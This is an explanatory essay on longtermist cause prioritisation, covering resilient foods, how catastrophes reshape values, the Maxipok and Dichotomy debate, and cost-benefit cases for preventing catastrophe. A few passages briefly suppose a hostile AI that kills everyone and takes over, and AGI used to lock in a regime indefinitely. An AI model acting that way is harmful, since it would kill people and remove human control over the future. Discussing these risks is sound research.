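The survey only weakly supports the higher figures. Only eight of 32 researchers replied, and four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, the organisation that promotes resilient foods and conducted the survey. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this probably biased the answers towards their conclusion. The definition of loss also matters. *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, which describes an earlier version of the model, expanded it beyond failure to recover to include a greater risk of totalitarianism and worse values in future AI systems. Resilient foods then did about ten times better relative to AI safety than before, though other inputs had also changed.

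The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published several evaluations of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. One evaluator called Sandberg's version of the model effectively a survey of one person. They also thought it absurd on its face that $86 million could prevent some 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, and warned that comparing food only with AI safety could make a mediocre project look excellent if the case for AI safety was poor. The researchers replied that Sandberg had not seen the survey version's inputs, and conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low. The model is good evidence for spending the first few million dollars on resilient foods, but much weaker evidence for putting food ahead of AI safety as both budgets grow.

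### The deaths themselves

None of these calculations includes the number of people who die. If a catastrophe killed four billion people and full recovery was certain, u would be zero, and so would the catastrophe's weight. Yet if such a catastrophe had a 5% chance of happening and extinction had a 0.1% chance, the expected deaths would be 200 million from the catastrophe and 8 million from extinction.

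Adding the deaths to the formula makes little difference if the future is very large and every life counts equally. Four billion deaths are 0.004% of 10¹⁴ future lives, so including them is like raising u by 0.004 percentage points, while the break-even value is 2%. If the future is smaller, the deaths alone can make the mass catastrophe outweigh extinction. In the simplest version of Thorstad's model, with ten billion lives a century and a 20% risk of extinction in each, surviving this century is worth about 50 billion lives. Four billion deaths are 8% of that, so the mass catastrophe has four times the weight of extinction even if recovery is certain.

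## How a mass catastrophe could change later values and institutions

Even if industry returned, the world might have slavery, censorship and frequent wars. If the world stayed that way, the catastrophe would have deprived humanity of much of its future.

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) sorts humanity's possible futures into four classes. Torres was one of the fourteen co-authors. In "status quo" trajectories, civilisation stays broadly as it is now, which they think is unlikely to last. In "catastrophe" trajectories, one or more events seriously harm it. In "technological transformation" trajectories, breakthroughs in fields like AI or biotechnology put it on a fundamentally different course, and in "astronomical" trajectories it spreads beyond the Earth. A future can belong to several classes, since the survivors of a catastrophe might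 rebuild and later settle space.

They drew these futures as lines showing the size of civilisation over time, and noted that graphs of average welfare or inequality could look different. The size lines would not distinguish a rebuilt democracy from a rebuilt tyranny of the same size.

Their sketches also show how a delay alone could do permanent damage. Suppose civilisation doubles in size every century, and a catastrophe sets it back *n* centuries. Its size after *t* centuries is then 2ᵗ⁻ⁿ instead of 2ᵗ. A three-century delay therefore leaves it an eighth as large as it would otherwise have been, for as long as growth continues. If growth eventually stops at a fixed ceiling, the delayed civilisation catches up.

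A change in values or institutions has to meet three conditions to count as a trajectory change. It must last for an extremely long time, it must be avoidable (something that would have happened anyway doesn't count), and it must be morally significant. Slavery or permanent tyranny would easily meet the third condition, but the other two are much harder to establish.

### From a catastrophe to a worse future

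Beckstead described several ways a catastrophe could change later values and institutions, starting with its effect on science. Scientists learn much of their craft by working alongside other scientists, and they need able students, inventors who can apply their discoveries, and institutions that pay for the work. Only some places have all of these. If a catastrophe hit those places hardest, research could stall for decades or slow to its pre-industrial pace, even if libraries survived.

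A technological stall of a few decades isn't a trajectory change, but it could do lasting harm. People could keep using existing technology, including weapons, without being able to improve it, so a second disaster might kill them off during the stall. They might also burn the remaining fossil fuels before anyone found a replacement. If scientific culture never returned, the stagnation itself would be permanent.

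A catastrophe could also shift power from open societies to authoritarian ones without changing anyone's opinions, by killing more people in the open societies. An authoritarian state as influential as the United States was in 2015 could then hold back science or impose its institutions on others. Whether power shifts this way depends on where the disaster strikes. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia would devastate countries of both kinds, and a pandemic might do the most damage in countries whose governments hid it.

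Renewed war between states is a third possibility. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme, and a similar programme with better technology might produce a weapon that killed everyone. The first catastrophe would then have led to extinction, which is lasting but isn't strictly a trajectory change.

Values could also change more directly. Beckstead suggested that tolerance might depend on scientific culture and be just as fragile. He also suggested that a less tolerant culture could come to dominate a connected world. Social hierarchies can last a long time. Caste has influenced whom people marry in India for thousands of years, though that is very short compared with a future of millions of years.

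Such changes would most plausibly become permanent through technology. Beckstead worried that irreversible mistakes with superintelligent AI, genetic enhancement or geoengineering would be more likely if less careful people developed these technologies in a violent world under an authoritarian regime. To last a million years, intolerant values would only have to prevail when somebody gained the means to lock them in.

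The time between the catastrophe and the arrival of advanced AI therefore matters. If rebuilding took three thousand years, values might change many times before anyone built advanced AI, and the first survivors' outlook might hardly matter. If the catastrophe left industry intact and advanced AI was only a few years away, a temporary turn towards authoritarian rule could be much more dangerous. In this way, a smaller catastrophe could do more lasting harm than a larger one.

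Whether the harm would be avoidable depends on how much of moral progress is luck. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Christopher Brown argued that the way slavery became unacceptable suggests that such progress is far from inevitable. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Nations Fail* gives some reason for optimism. In their theory, countries exploited by a small elite can grow while catching up, but only countries with inclusive institutions keep producing new ideas. If they are right, open societies would tend to come out ahead again after a collapse.

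Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, discusses that theory in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). He thinks technology is more inevitable than democracy because military rivalry forces states to improve their technology, and he gives China as an example of a technologically advanced country without democracy. If he is right, competition after a catastrophe would restore industry more reliably than it would restore democracy.

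### The Black Death and the world wars

The Black Death killed between 30% and 60% of Europe's people, which made labour scarce. In Western Europe, surviving peasants could demand better terms or leave for another lord's land, and serfdom declined. Wages stayed higher for around 250 years. In much of Eastern Europe, lords eventually tightened their control over the peasants instead.

Dittmar and Bosshart, in *Political Competition and Economic Divergence*, compared cities in eastern and western Germany, whose economies had developed similarly before the plague. After the plague, construction and manufacturing in the east fell by a third relative to their earlier trend and to the western cities. Local self-government advanced only in the west. They attribute the split to earlier political differences, since power was already more fragmented in the west before the plague.

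So the same disease was followed by freer institutions in one region and harsher ones in another, and the differences lasted for centuries. This is good evidence that a mass catastrophe can redirect a society, but we can't predict from it which direction a society would take after the next one. It is also unclear whether serfdom in Western Europe would have survived without the plague.

When a reader pointed out that the Black Death had benefited many survivors, Beckstead accepted that it may have promoted social progress. But he replied that it struck before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so it can't show whether such progress would survive a similar shock. Unlike a nuclear war, the plague also left fields, tools and buildings intact, so each survivor had more to work with.

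The world wars happened in industrial societies, but they killed a much smaller share of humanity, at most about 4% each by the estimates Beckstead cites. The First World War killed scientists such as the physicist Henry Moseley and helped cause the Second. The Second produced the first atomic bombs, but also led governments to found the United Nations. Beckstead notes that the war could have ended less favourably, with serious consequences for social progress. The recovery that followed is therefore weak evidence that good institutions return by themselves.

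### What disasters do to trust and politics

Smaller disasters are common enough to study statistically. *Epidemics and Trust*, by Aassve, Alfani and colleagues, looked for lasting effects of the 1918 influenza pandemic on trust. Nobody surveyed trust at the time, so the paper used American surveys from 1978 to 2018 that asked whether most people can be trusted. Because children partly inherit their parents' attitudes, the answers of people whose ancestors emigrated to the United States before 1918 give a rough measure of trust in the ancestors' home country before the pandemic. The answers of people whose ancestors emigrated later give a rough measure of trust there afterward.

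Across 18 countries, each additional influenza death per thousand inhabitants lowered trust by 1.4 percentage points. The fall was larger in countries that had stayed neutral in the First World War, perhaps because their newspapers could report the pandemic freely. The method is indirect, since it uses respondents' ages and generations to infer when their families emigrated. Aassve and colleagues warn against generalising to other epidemics. Scaling the estimate up to a catastrophe that killed 10% of people, or 100 per thousand, would give an impossible fall of 140 percentage points.

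*Trusting Others During a Pandemic* found no clear effect of COVID-19 on average trust in its survey. After adjustment, average trust was 0.04 points below the expected level on a 0-to-10 scale, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In Liberia, by contrast, *The impact of the Ebola virus disease (EVD) epidemic on agricultural production* reports that almost 45% of respondents said they had lost trust in the government during the epidemic.

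Authoritarian attitudes changed little during COVID-19. *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans’ Endorsement* cites surveys from before and during the pandemic in which authoritarianism rose by about 0.15 standard deviations in Poland and 0.05 in the United Kingdom. In Germany, *Changes in authoritarianism before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* found lower scores in 2020 than in 2017, contrary to its hypothesis.

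The evidence of effects on governments is stronger. Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022), in *Storm Autocracies*, compared island countries hit by storms with island countries that were not, using data from 1950 to 2020. Because storms strike at unpredictable times, the comparison can separate their effect from that of a country's earlier politics. A standard measure of democracy fell by 4.25% in the year after a storm. Rahman and colleagues suggest that governments provide disaster relief while tightening political control, and that citizens accept this because they need the help. For instance, a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic less than a month after Rafael Trujillo became president in 1930. He provided relief and imposed martial law until 1934, by which time he had silenced all open opposition.

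The same analysis found no such effect in the average coastal or landlocked country. Rahman and colleagues also cite Brückner and Ciccone's finding that democracy scores in sub-Saharan Africa improved after poor rains reduced incomes. The IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, estimates that natural disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, mainly through emergency powers that can be hard to reverse. In the United States, however, *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) found that disasters gave incumbents only a brief boost, which had vanished by election day if the disaster came early in the term. Recent disasters also lowered turnout.

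Most of these effects are small or last a few years at most, and none of the disasters killed close to a tenth of humanity. The studies support the first link in several of Beckstead's chains, but they provide very little evidence on whether the damage would last a thousand years.

### Warnings, delays and bad institutions

A catastrophe might also make the long-run future better. One argument is that it would frighten the survivors into preparing for something worse. Beckstead replied that people tend to learn narrow lessons. People still cite the 1918 pandemic when arguing for better defences against disease, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. A reader objected that the pandemic wasn't caused by a failure of international cooperation, and that a disaster caused by such a failure might teach people to cooperate in general. Beckstead doubted this, because many wars have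 arisen from such failures without making it noticeably easier to cooperate on climate change.

The founding of the United Nations suggests that the lessons can be somewhat broader than he allowed. Tomasik calls this kind of effect "inoculation", but he thinks slippery slopes are usually stronger, since wars create hostility that causes further wars.

Another argument is that if a catastrophe set industry back further than science and morality, humanity might have time to become wiser before it developed the most dangerous technologies. Beckstead thought it hard to prepare for a technology decades ahead, because nobody yet knows what work will be needed. He put more weight on the quality of the people and institutions in charge when the technology arrives. The same reader pointed out that these might improve during the extra time. Beckstead agreed, but saw no reason to expect a catastrophe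 to slow technology more than social progress.

His answer rests partly on a 2015 judgement that conditions were favourable by historical standards and civilisation was on course to be reasonably well prepared. Anyone who thinks the world is badly prepared for advanced AI has less reason to fear a change of course. The IGCC describes a less encouraging world, in which populists are winning elections and autocracies are gaining ground.

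Finally, a catastrophe might destroy some bad institutions. Modern civilisation has damaged the environment, wiped out traditional cultures and treated animals terribly. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and note that if animal suffering counts, the total value of the present world may be negative. Beckstead thought progress had done more good than harm, and that people could correct its faults with far less harm than a catastrophe would cause. The second point is a conclusive reason not to welcome a catastrophe, but the world that followed one could still be better or worse than ours.

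### War and the chances of compromise

Tomasik's own argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. Catastrophes make war more likely, and war makes governments develop technology faster, take more risks and trust each other less. Countries might then race to build any working AGI, so that the winner could impose its aims on everyone else. In a more peaceful world, they could cooperate on a system that gave people with many moral outlooks part of what they wanted. Tomasik guessed that a race could make the future 10% to 1,000% worse than a cautious approach would.

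His main evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. The Second World War led to the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 130,000 people, and the harsh settlement after the 1971 war with India spurred Pakistan's programme. These cases support the link between war and arms races, but the countries still had working governments and industries. A state that had lost its power stations could hardly race to build AGI. The argument therefore applies best to catastrophes that leave the major powers damaged, hostile and still able to compete.

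It also supports prevention more than recovery. Tomasik wanted to avoid the disorder that follows a catastrophe. Disaster shelters would keep people alive but wouldn't prevent that disorder, and he worried that the survivors' descendants might spread suffering through space.

In 2015 Tomasik added a note saying he was less hopeful that reducing catastrophic risks was good from a purely negative utilitarian standpoint, which counts only suffering, because some threats, such as engineered diseases, had a significant chance of killing everyone instead of just causing conflict. For somebody who expects space settlement to multiply suffering, extinction could be the better result. The note doesn't change his account of war and compromise, but counting only suffering reverses the conclusion. Still, he had written that nobody should support a catastrophe on such grounds, partly because so many other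 people care about preventing one.

### Why the direction is so hard to establish

One plausible chain of events is enough to show that a catastrophe could make the long-run future worse. To show that it would do so on average, we'd have to add up every chain that could make the future better or worse, accounting for how likely each one is, how much its effects matter and how long they last.

Aldred (2022), in *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, asked readers to imagine 100 worlds like ours in which 90% of people die and technology later recovers fully, then estimate in how many humanity's values would be worse in the long run and in how many they would be better. The table shows four answers. The last column is an added illustration that assumes worse values would destroy 10% of the future's value and better ones would add 10%.

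| Who answered | Worse | Similar | Better | Average change in the future's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldred | 50 | 20 | 30 | −2% |
| A reader who had led a discussion group on *The Precipice* | 45 | 0 | 55 | +1% |
| A reader with "almost no idea" | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0% |
| The most pessimistic reader | 69 | 30 | 1 | −6.8% |

These are informal guesses, but the differences between them matter. In the earlier example, the catastrophe has a 5% chance and extinction has a 0.1% chance, so the two have equal weight if the expected loss from the catastrophe is 2%. Aldred's guess would make them equal even if there were no risk that industry never returns. Under the most pessimistic guess, the catastrophe would have 3.4 times the weight of extinction. The second guess would reduce the catastrophe's weight.

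Much of the disagreement is about whether today's values are typical of what history could have produced, and we have only one history to judge from. If they are typical, survivors who remembered even some of our moral ideas would start well ahead of people three thousand years ago, and might end up with better values than ours. If we have been unusually lucky, rebuilding would probably produce worse values. Another reader expected most modern values to survive unless at least 99% of people died. If that is right, much of the dispute would disappear.

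People also disagree about what counts as an improvement, and better historical evidence wouldn't resolve that disagreement. Aldred listed democracy, individualism, equality and secularism as examples of good values, but many religious people would object to secularism.

The average effect also depends on the size of the possible gains and losses, not just their odds. Tomasik thinks the future could worsen by more than it could improve. If worse values destroyed 20% of the future's value and better ones still added 10%, the second answer in the table would go from an average gain of 1% to an average loss of 3.5%, even though a reader who gives that answer thinks better values are more likely than worse ones.

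## Whether the future is either near-best or near-worthless

All four answers to Aldred's question assume that a catastrophe could leave the future somewhat better or somewhat worse. Some people who put existential risk first expect instead that a civilisation that survives long enough will end up either about as good as it could be or nearly worthless. If they are right, any change that a catastrophe makes to the survivors' values will eventually either fade or end in an existential catastrophe. Someone who followed Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would then miss nothing important about the far future.

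### Beckstead's adjustment

The dispute goes back to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which argued that each year's delay in settling space prevents a vast number of happy lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that utilitarians should care more about safety than speed, because what matters most is whether humanity ever settles space.

*A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead 2013) agrees that the far future matters most. Bostrom had good arguments for putting existential risk reduction ahead of faster progress and ordinary good deeds, but he had not shown that it beats every other way of permanently changing the future's course. If Thomas Edison had never invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, and the world would probably look much the same. The US Constitution is different, because its drafters could easily have written another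 document, and theirs is now hard to amend.

Beckstead proposed judging actions by all such changes of course, with existential catastrophe as an extreme case. He thought this made the argument strictly more plausible, though less focused. His proposal also gave some support to broad work, such as improving education or political systems, because nobody can predict most small changes of course well enough to plan for them one by one.

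Bostrom replied that weakening a principle makes it safer, but that a principle weakened far enough amounts to "do what is best" and is useless. He thought the idea of existential risk was most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time. But he did not rule out futures in between, because he allowed that global values and cooperation might vary by degrees and affect the long-term outcome by degrees.

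### Existential impact and trajectory impact

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, January 2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi turned Bostrom's remark into an explicit assumption they call Dichotomy. The assumption is that possible futures form two clusters, one near zero in value and one very good, with little in between, and that nothing we do can put the future anywhere else. If differences within each cluster are also small, we can make a large difference only by moving probability from the bad cluster to the good one.

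To test this, they split the value of an action *x* into two parts:

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

Pₓ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do *x*, and Kₓ is the expected value of the future if we do *x* and avoid one. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for a baseline action *b*, in which we waste the time or money. If we count a future after an existential catastrophe as zero, the gain in expected value from doing *x* instead of *b* is PₓKₓ − P_bK_b. This gain has two parts. The first, the "existential impact", comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, the "trajectory impact", comes from changing how good the future is without one.

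MacAskill and Assadi then imagine that small terrorist groups can build biological weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control. Every surviving future would be worth 5% less. If we set the value of the future without the world government at 1, the two parts are

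existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01

trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05.

The world government does more harm than good, with a net loss of 0.04, yet Maxipok recommends it.

The result depends on counting only one century's risk. If the 1% risk applied in each of ten centuries, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving all ten (0.99¹⁰). A guaranteed future worth 0.95 would then be better than a 90% chance of one worth 1.

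The same split can show what Maxipok leaves out about a mass catastrophe. Suppose a nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening, industry is certain to return afterwards, and the rebuilt civilisation is permanently worth 5% less. Preventing the war has no existential impact, but its trajectory impact is about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, two and a half times the benefit of removing the 0.1% risk of extinction in the earlier example. If Dichotomy is true, however, neither case can arise, because no future is just 5% worse than another.

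### Whether good societies converge

Bostrom suggests that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible may eventually be drawn to 90%, much as a planet's gravity captures an object that comes close enough. This is the most important defence of Dichotomy for mass catastrophes, because it implies that a damaged civilisation would recover.

MacAskill and Assadi offer the counterexample of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Society could turn out in a great many ways, depending on what the dictator wanted.

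A more subtle argument for convergence is based on the possibility that people in the far future may be extraordinarily rich. In this argument, a person's utility is f(x) + g(y), where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral aims. If f levels off while g keeps rising in a straight line, then a rich enough person will spend nearly all extra money on moral aims, even if they care only slightly about those aims.

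But some selfish wants never level off, such as a wish to live as long as possible or to collect star systems as a hobby. Others level off for one person but not for a group. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive can stop once they are, but if many people want this, they will compete without limit. Moral aims can also be mistaken; for example, rich people might fill the galaxy with temples to a favourite god.

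These replies show that convergence isn't inevitable, which is all MacAskill and Assadi need, but they don't show how likely it is. History can't settle this, because even the split between eastern and western Europe after the Black Death lasted only centuries, which is far too short to show what would happen over a million years.

### Whether value has an upper limit

Dichotomy might also hold if a near-best future is easy to reach. Suppose the value of an outcome is

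V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ),

where each v is one individual's wellbeing and f always rises but never passes some ceiling. If the ceiling is low, almost any decent future will come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a world of a hundred billion happy and free people, with little suffering and no war, on an Earth that has become a natural paradise. They would not give up such a world for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If they are right to refuse, nothing is a thousand times better than this.

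However, the ceiling has to fall within a narrow range, low enough for most futures to get near it but high enough that the present world isn't already near it, or there would be little left to gain from survival. A ceiling on total value also makes our choices depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens have fared. If the universe already contains a great deal of wellbeing, anything we add covers only a tiny stretch of the curve, which is almost straight, so we should act much as if there were no ceiling.

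A further problem is that value may have a ceiling but no floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. Humanity could in principle reach about 10²² star systems. If a good life for the people of one system is already close to the ceiling, the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Even a minuscule chance of that future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation and so favor extinction, which Maxipok certainly doesn't recommend. Many people distrust arguments that rely on such tiny probabilities, but a ceiling without a floor doesn't stop tiny chances of terrible outcomes from dominating the expected value.

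### Whether the best is far better than the rest

The remaining defence is that the most efficient way of turning resources into value may be over a thousand times better than nearly anything else people are likely to do with them. A future devoted to it would then be enormously good, and almost any other future would be close to worthless by comparison. This defence requires neither convergence nor a ceiling.

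Whether the future will be either near-best or near-worthless depends on what people are likely to do. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter have no value, but people don't pick arrangements at random. They regularly build working cars, even though very few possible arrangements of matter are working cars, so the rarity of valuable arrangements is not good evidence that the future will be at one extreme or the other.

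The evidence on human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some sign that pleasure does too. Most people would also probably prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience.

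We can infer little from this about beings very different from us, since humans did not evolve to be happy. A twofold difference between two memories is also weak evidence for a thousandfold difference between two civilisations. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic, which seems right.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, the future could fall between near-best and near-worthless, because different groups may use their resources differently. Suppose that groups devoted to the best uses hold 30% of resources when humanity settles space, and everyone else produces almost nothing of value. The future then achieves about 30% of the value it could have. Raising the devoted groups' share to 31% would improve the future without preventing an existential catastrophe.

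One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that with a huge number of groups, the good and the bad would average out. Most futures would then have a similar total value, and the priority would be to avoid extinction before the division. This argument holds only if the groups' values vary independently. If a war has already made most of the settlers' ancestors less tolerant, for example, having more groups won't cancel out that effect.

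Uncertainty also counts against relying on Dichotomy. In the world-government case, suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the government would do no lasting harm and a 20% chance that it would cause the 5% loss. The expected trajectory impact is 0.2 × −0.05 = −0.01, which cancels the existential gain. They would need to be more than 80% confident that the government would do no lasting harm to favour it.

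That calculation assumes that the stakes are equal on both views. If the best futures are far more valuable when Dichotomy is true, Dichotomy could dominate the decision even if it is unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi object that this reasoning leads to ever more extreme views. A view on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest would lose out to a less likely view on which it is a hundred thousand times better, which would in turn lose out to one on which it is ten billion times better.

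### Lock-in

Someone could give up Dichotomy and still follow Maxipok if the effects of every other change eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support a narrower rule, to keep civilisation going in some form. A hostile AI that killed everyone might build a civilisation of its own, so the narrower rule gives no reason to prevent a takeover. To object to a takeover, people have to believe that an event this century can predictably make a lasting civilisation better or worse.

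They also think changes could last, because AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Its makers would train it to understand and enforce the constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. The makers could reload the original periodically to check that its successors had kept the same goals. Space settlement could have a similar effect if star systems are easy to defend, since whoever first held a system could keep it. A dictator who seized power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and reach AGI within those twenty years.

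MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill guesses that what happens this century will settle about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. These are personal judgements. When MacAskill debated the question online in 2025, another participant's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely as lock-in.

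MacAskill also argues that extinction may be less final than it looks. If most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation at more than 50%, and he gives about even odds that aliens will one day settle our part of the universe. These guesses imply about a 25% chance that nobody would take our place (0.5 × 0.5). If the replacements were as good as we are, extinction would be a quarter as bad as people usually assume. A change that made humanity's future 5% worse would then be a fifth as bad as extinction, rather than a twentieth. Most people who put extinction first would dispute the guesses, but their ranking also depends on how permanent the loss would be.

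If Dichotomy is false, improving the futures in which humanity survives may do a great deal of good. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and that the future will then be only 10% as good as it could be. Removing all the risk would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. But nobody can do either completely, and MacAskill calls the difficulty of making progress the strongest argument against his own view. His list of ways to steer the future includes preventing catastrophes short of extinction.

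### Whether Maxipok already covers these cases

Cotton-Barratt defends a weaker form of Dichotomy in his Effective Altruism Forum posts, collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. He finds it plausible that most lock-ins with predictable effects on the future's value would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. He allows for exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that does good things with its half and one that doesn't.

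On this view, the world-government case is unrealistic. A regime that locked in authoritarian control would probably reduce the future's value by far more than 5%. If forming a world government carried even a 2% chance of such a disaster, Maxipok would reject it for adding more existential risk than it removed.

For mass catastrophes, the two views may differ less than they seem. A war with a 5% chance of causing a lock-in that destroys nearly all of the future's value does about as much expected long-run damage as a war that is certain to make the future 5% worse, but Maxipok gives full weight to the first and none to the second. In practice, the disagreement depends on whether lasting damage to values usually stays mild or becomes drastic, and neither side has much evidence about that.

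Cotton-Barratt also objects that the paper attacks a stricter rule than Bostrom's. In MacAskill and Assadi's version, any action in the highest-stakes decisions that has close to the greatest possible overall impact (say, 90% of it) must also have close to the greatest possible existential impact (say, 88%). Bostrom offered only a rule of thumb, which can still be useful despite a counterexample. Cotton-Barratt would give it up only for practical guidance that worked better. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi offer useful suggestions but don't show that following them would do more good.

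This is a fair criticism of how much the world-government case can prove. Cotton-Barratt accepts, though, that the paper openly replaces the original rule, and that Bostrom and others have sometimes treated Maxipok as more than a rule of thumb. Another reader raised a practical point in Maxipok's favour, which is that rival governments could agree not to end the world much more easily than they could agree on which values to preserve.

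### Deaths under the revised ranking

MacAskill and Assadi would replace the sole focus on existential catastrophe with "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Examples include the legal rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. The nuclear war in the example above would also qualify, since preventing it adds about 0.25%. *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the paper, adds that none of this makes reducing existential risk less valuable in absolute terms.

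But it would qualify because of its effect on later values, not because of the people it killed. If civilisation were certain to recover with its values and institutions intact, the four billion deaths in the earlier example, 0.004% of 10¹⁴ future lives, would be one twenty-fifth of the threshold for a grand challenge. The revised ranking counts more kinds of long-run damage than Maxipok does, but it still ranks events by their effects on the far future, so by itself it doesn't answer Torres's complaint about present suffering. MacAskill treats long-term consequences as one part of morality. He leaves room for special obligations to people alive today, which he thinks generally favour preventing near-term catastrophes.

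## The case for preventing catastrophe that counts only living people

Those obligations to the living may by themselves justify a great deal of prevention. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations don't matter, because these events could kill billions of people. They use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's cost with what its benefits are worth to the people affected. American agencies already use it to judge major regulations.

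### What a statistical life is worth

Such an analysis has to put a monetary value on reducing the risk of death. Economists can ask people what they would pay for a lower risk, or infer it from what people spend on smoke alarms and the extra pay they get for dangerous jobs. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. That sum is the "value of a statistical life".

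Shulman and Thornley use official figures for 2021, when the main American value of a statistical life was $11.8 million and the low end of the range was about $7 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives $14.2 million for 2025. The figure has grown with prices and real incomes from $9.1 million for 2012.

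### The American calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next hundred years they borrow Ord's estimates of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%,

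or about 1.85% per decade. At least five in every nine people would die, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, some ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

These inputs are rough. Ord's figure for AI covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential, including kinds that most people would survive, and a full-scale nuclear war might kill fewer than 5 billion people. But the final sum uses only the reduction in risk, so the starting level matters only because it limits how large that reduction can be.

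The proposed measures include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, arms control and research on AI safety. One of the most expensive is a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would check wastewater and waterways for genetic traces of new pathogens. Shulman and Thornley estimate the total cost over ten years at $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. About 94% of the unrounded total would go to biological threats, and up to $10 billion each to nuclear risk and AI.

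They then assume that the whole package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. In other words, among a thousand worlds like ours, it would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They call this a low bar, and they rely on its plausibility instead of evidence about each measure. Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points, so

0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

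181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

The last line discounts the benefit by 7% a year, as if the government paid everything at the start and the risk fell only after ten years. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, which makes the benefit to them $517 billion, still more than the cost.

Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values throughout. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that estimate, an $11.8 million value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

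### Where the calculation fails

The least certain inputs are the size of the risk and the share of it that the package would remove. The next table shows the benefit to living Americans divided by the cost for different values of these two inputs, keeping the cautious values for everything else. The package fails wherever this ratio is below 1.

| Chance of a global catastrophe this decade | Package removes 1% of the risk | Removes 5% | Removes 25% |
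|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.5% | 0.06 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.3 |

Using the $11.8 million value and the 3% discount rate would multiply every number by about 2.5, but every case that fails would still fail. In 2022, the superforecasters gave one estimate for extinction and another for the death of a tenth of humanity, which together imply a chance of between 0.13% and 1.2% per decade that 5 billion people die. At those odds, the package would have to remove between 6% and 60% of the risk on the cautious values.

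Parts of the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the whole didn't. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad seem to come about once a century, so cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures cost. This is the best-supported part of the case, because it relies on an event that has already happened. At the other extreme, $10 billion for AI safety would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000, but nobody can measure a change that small.

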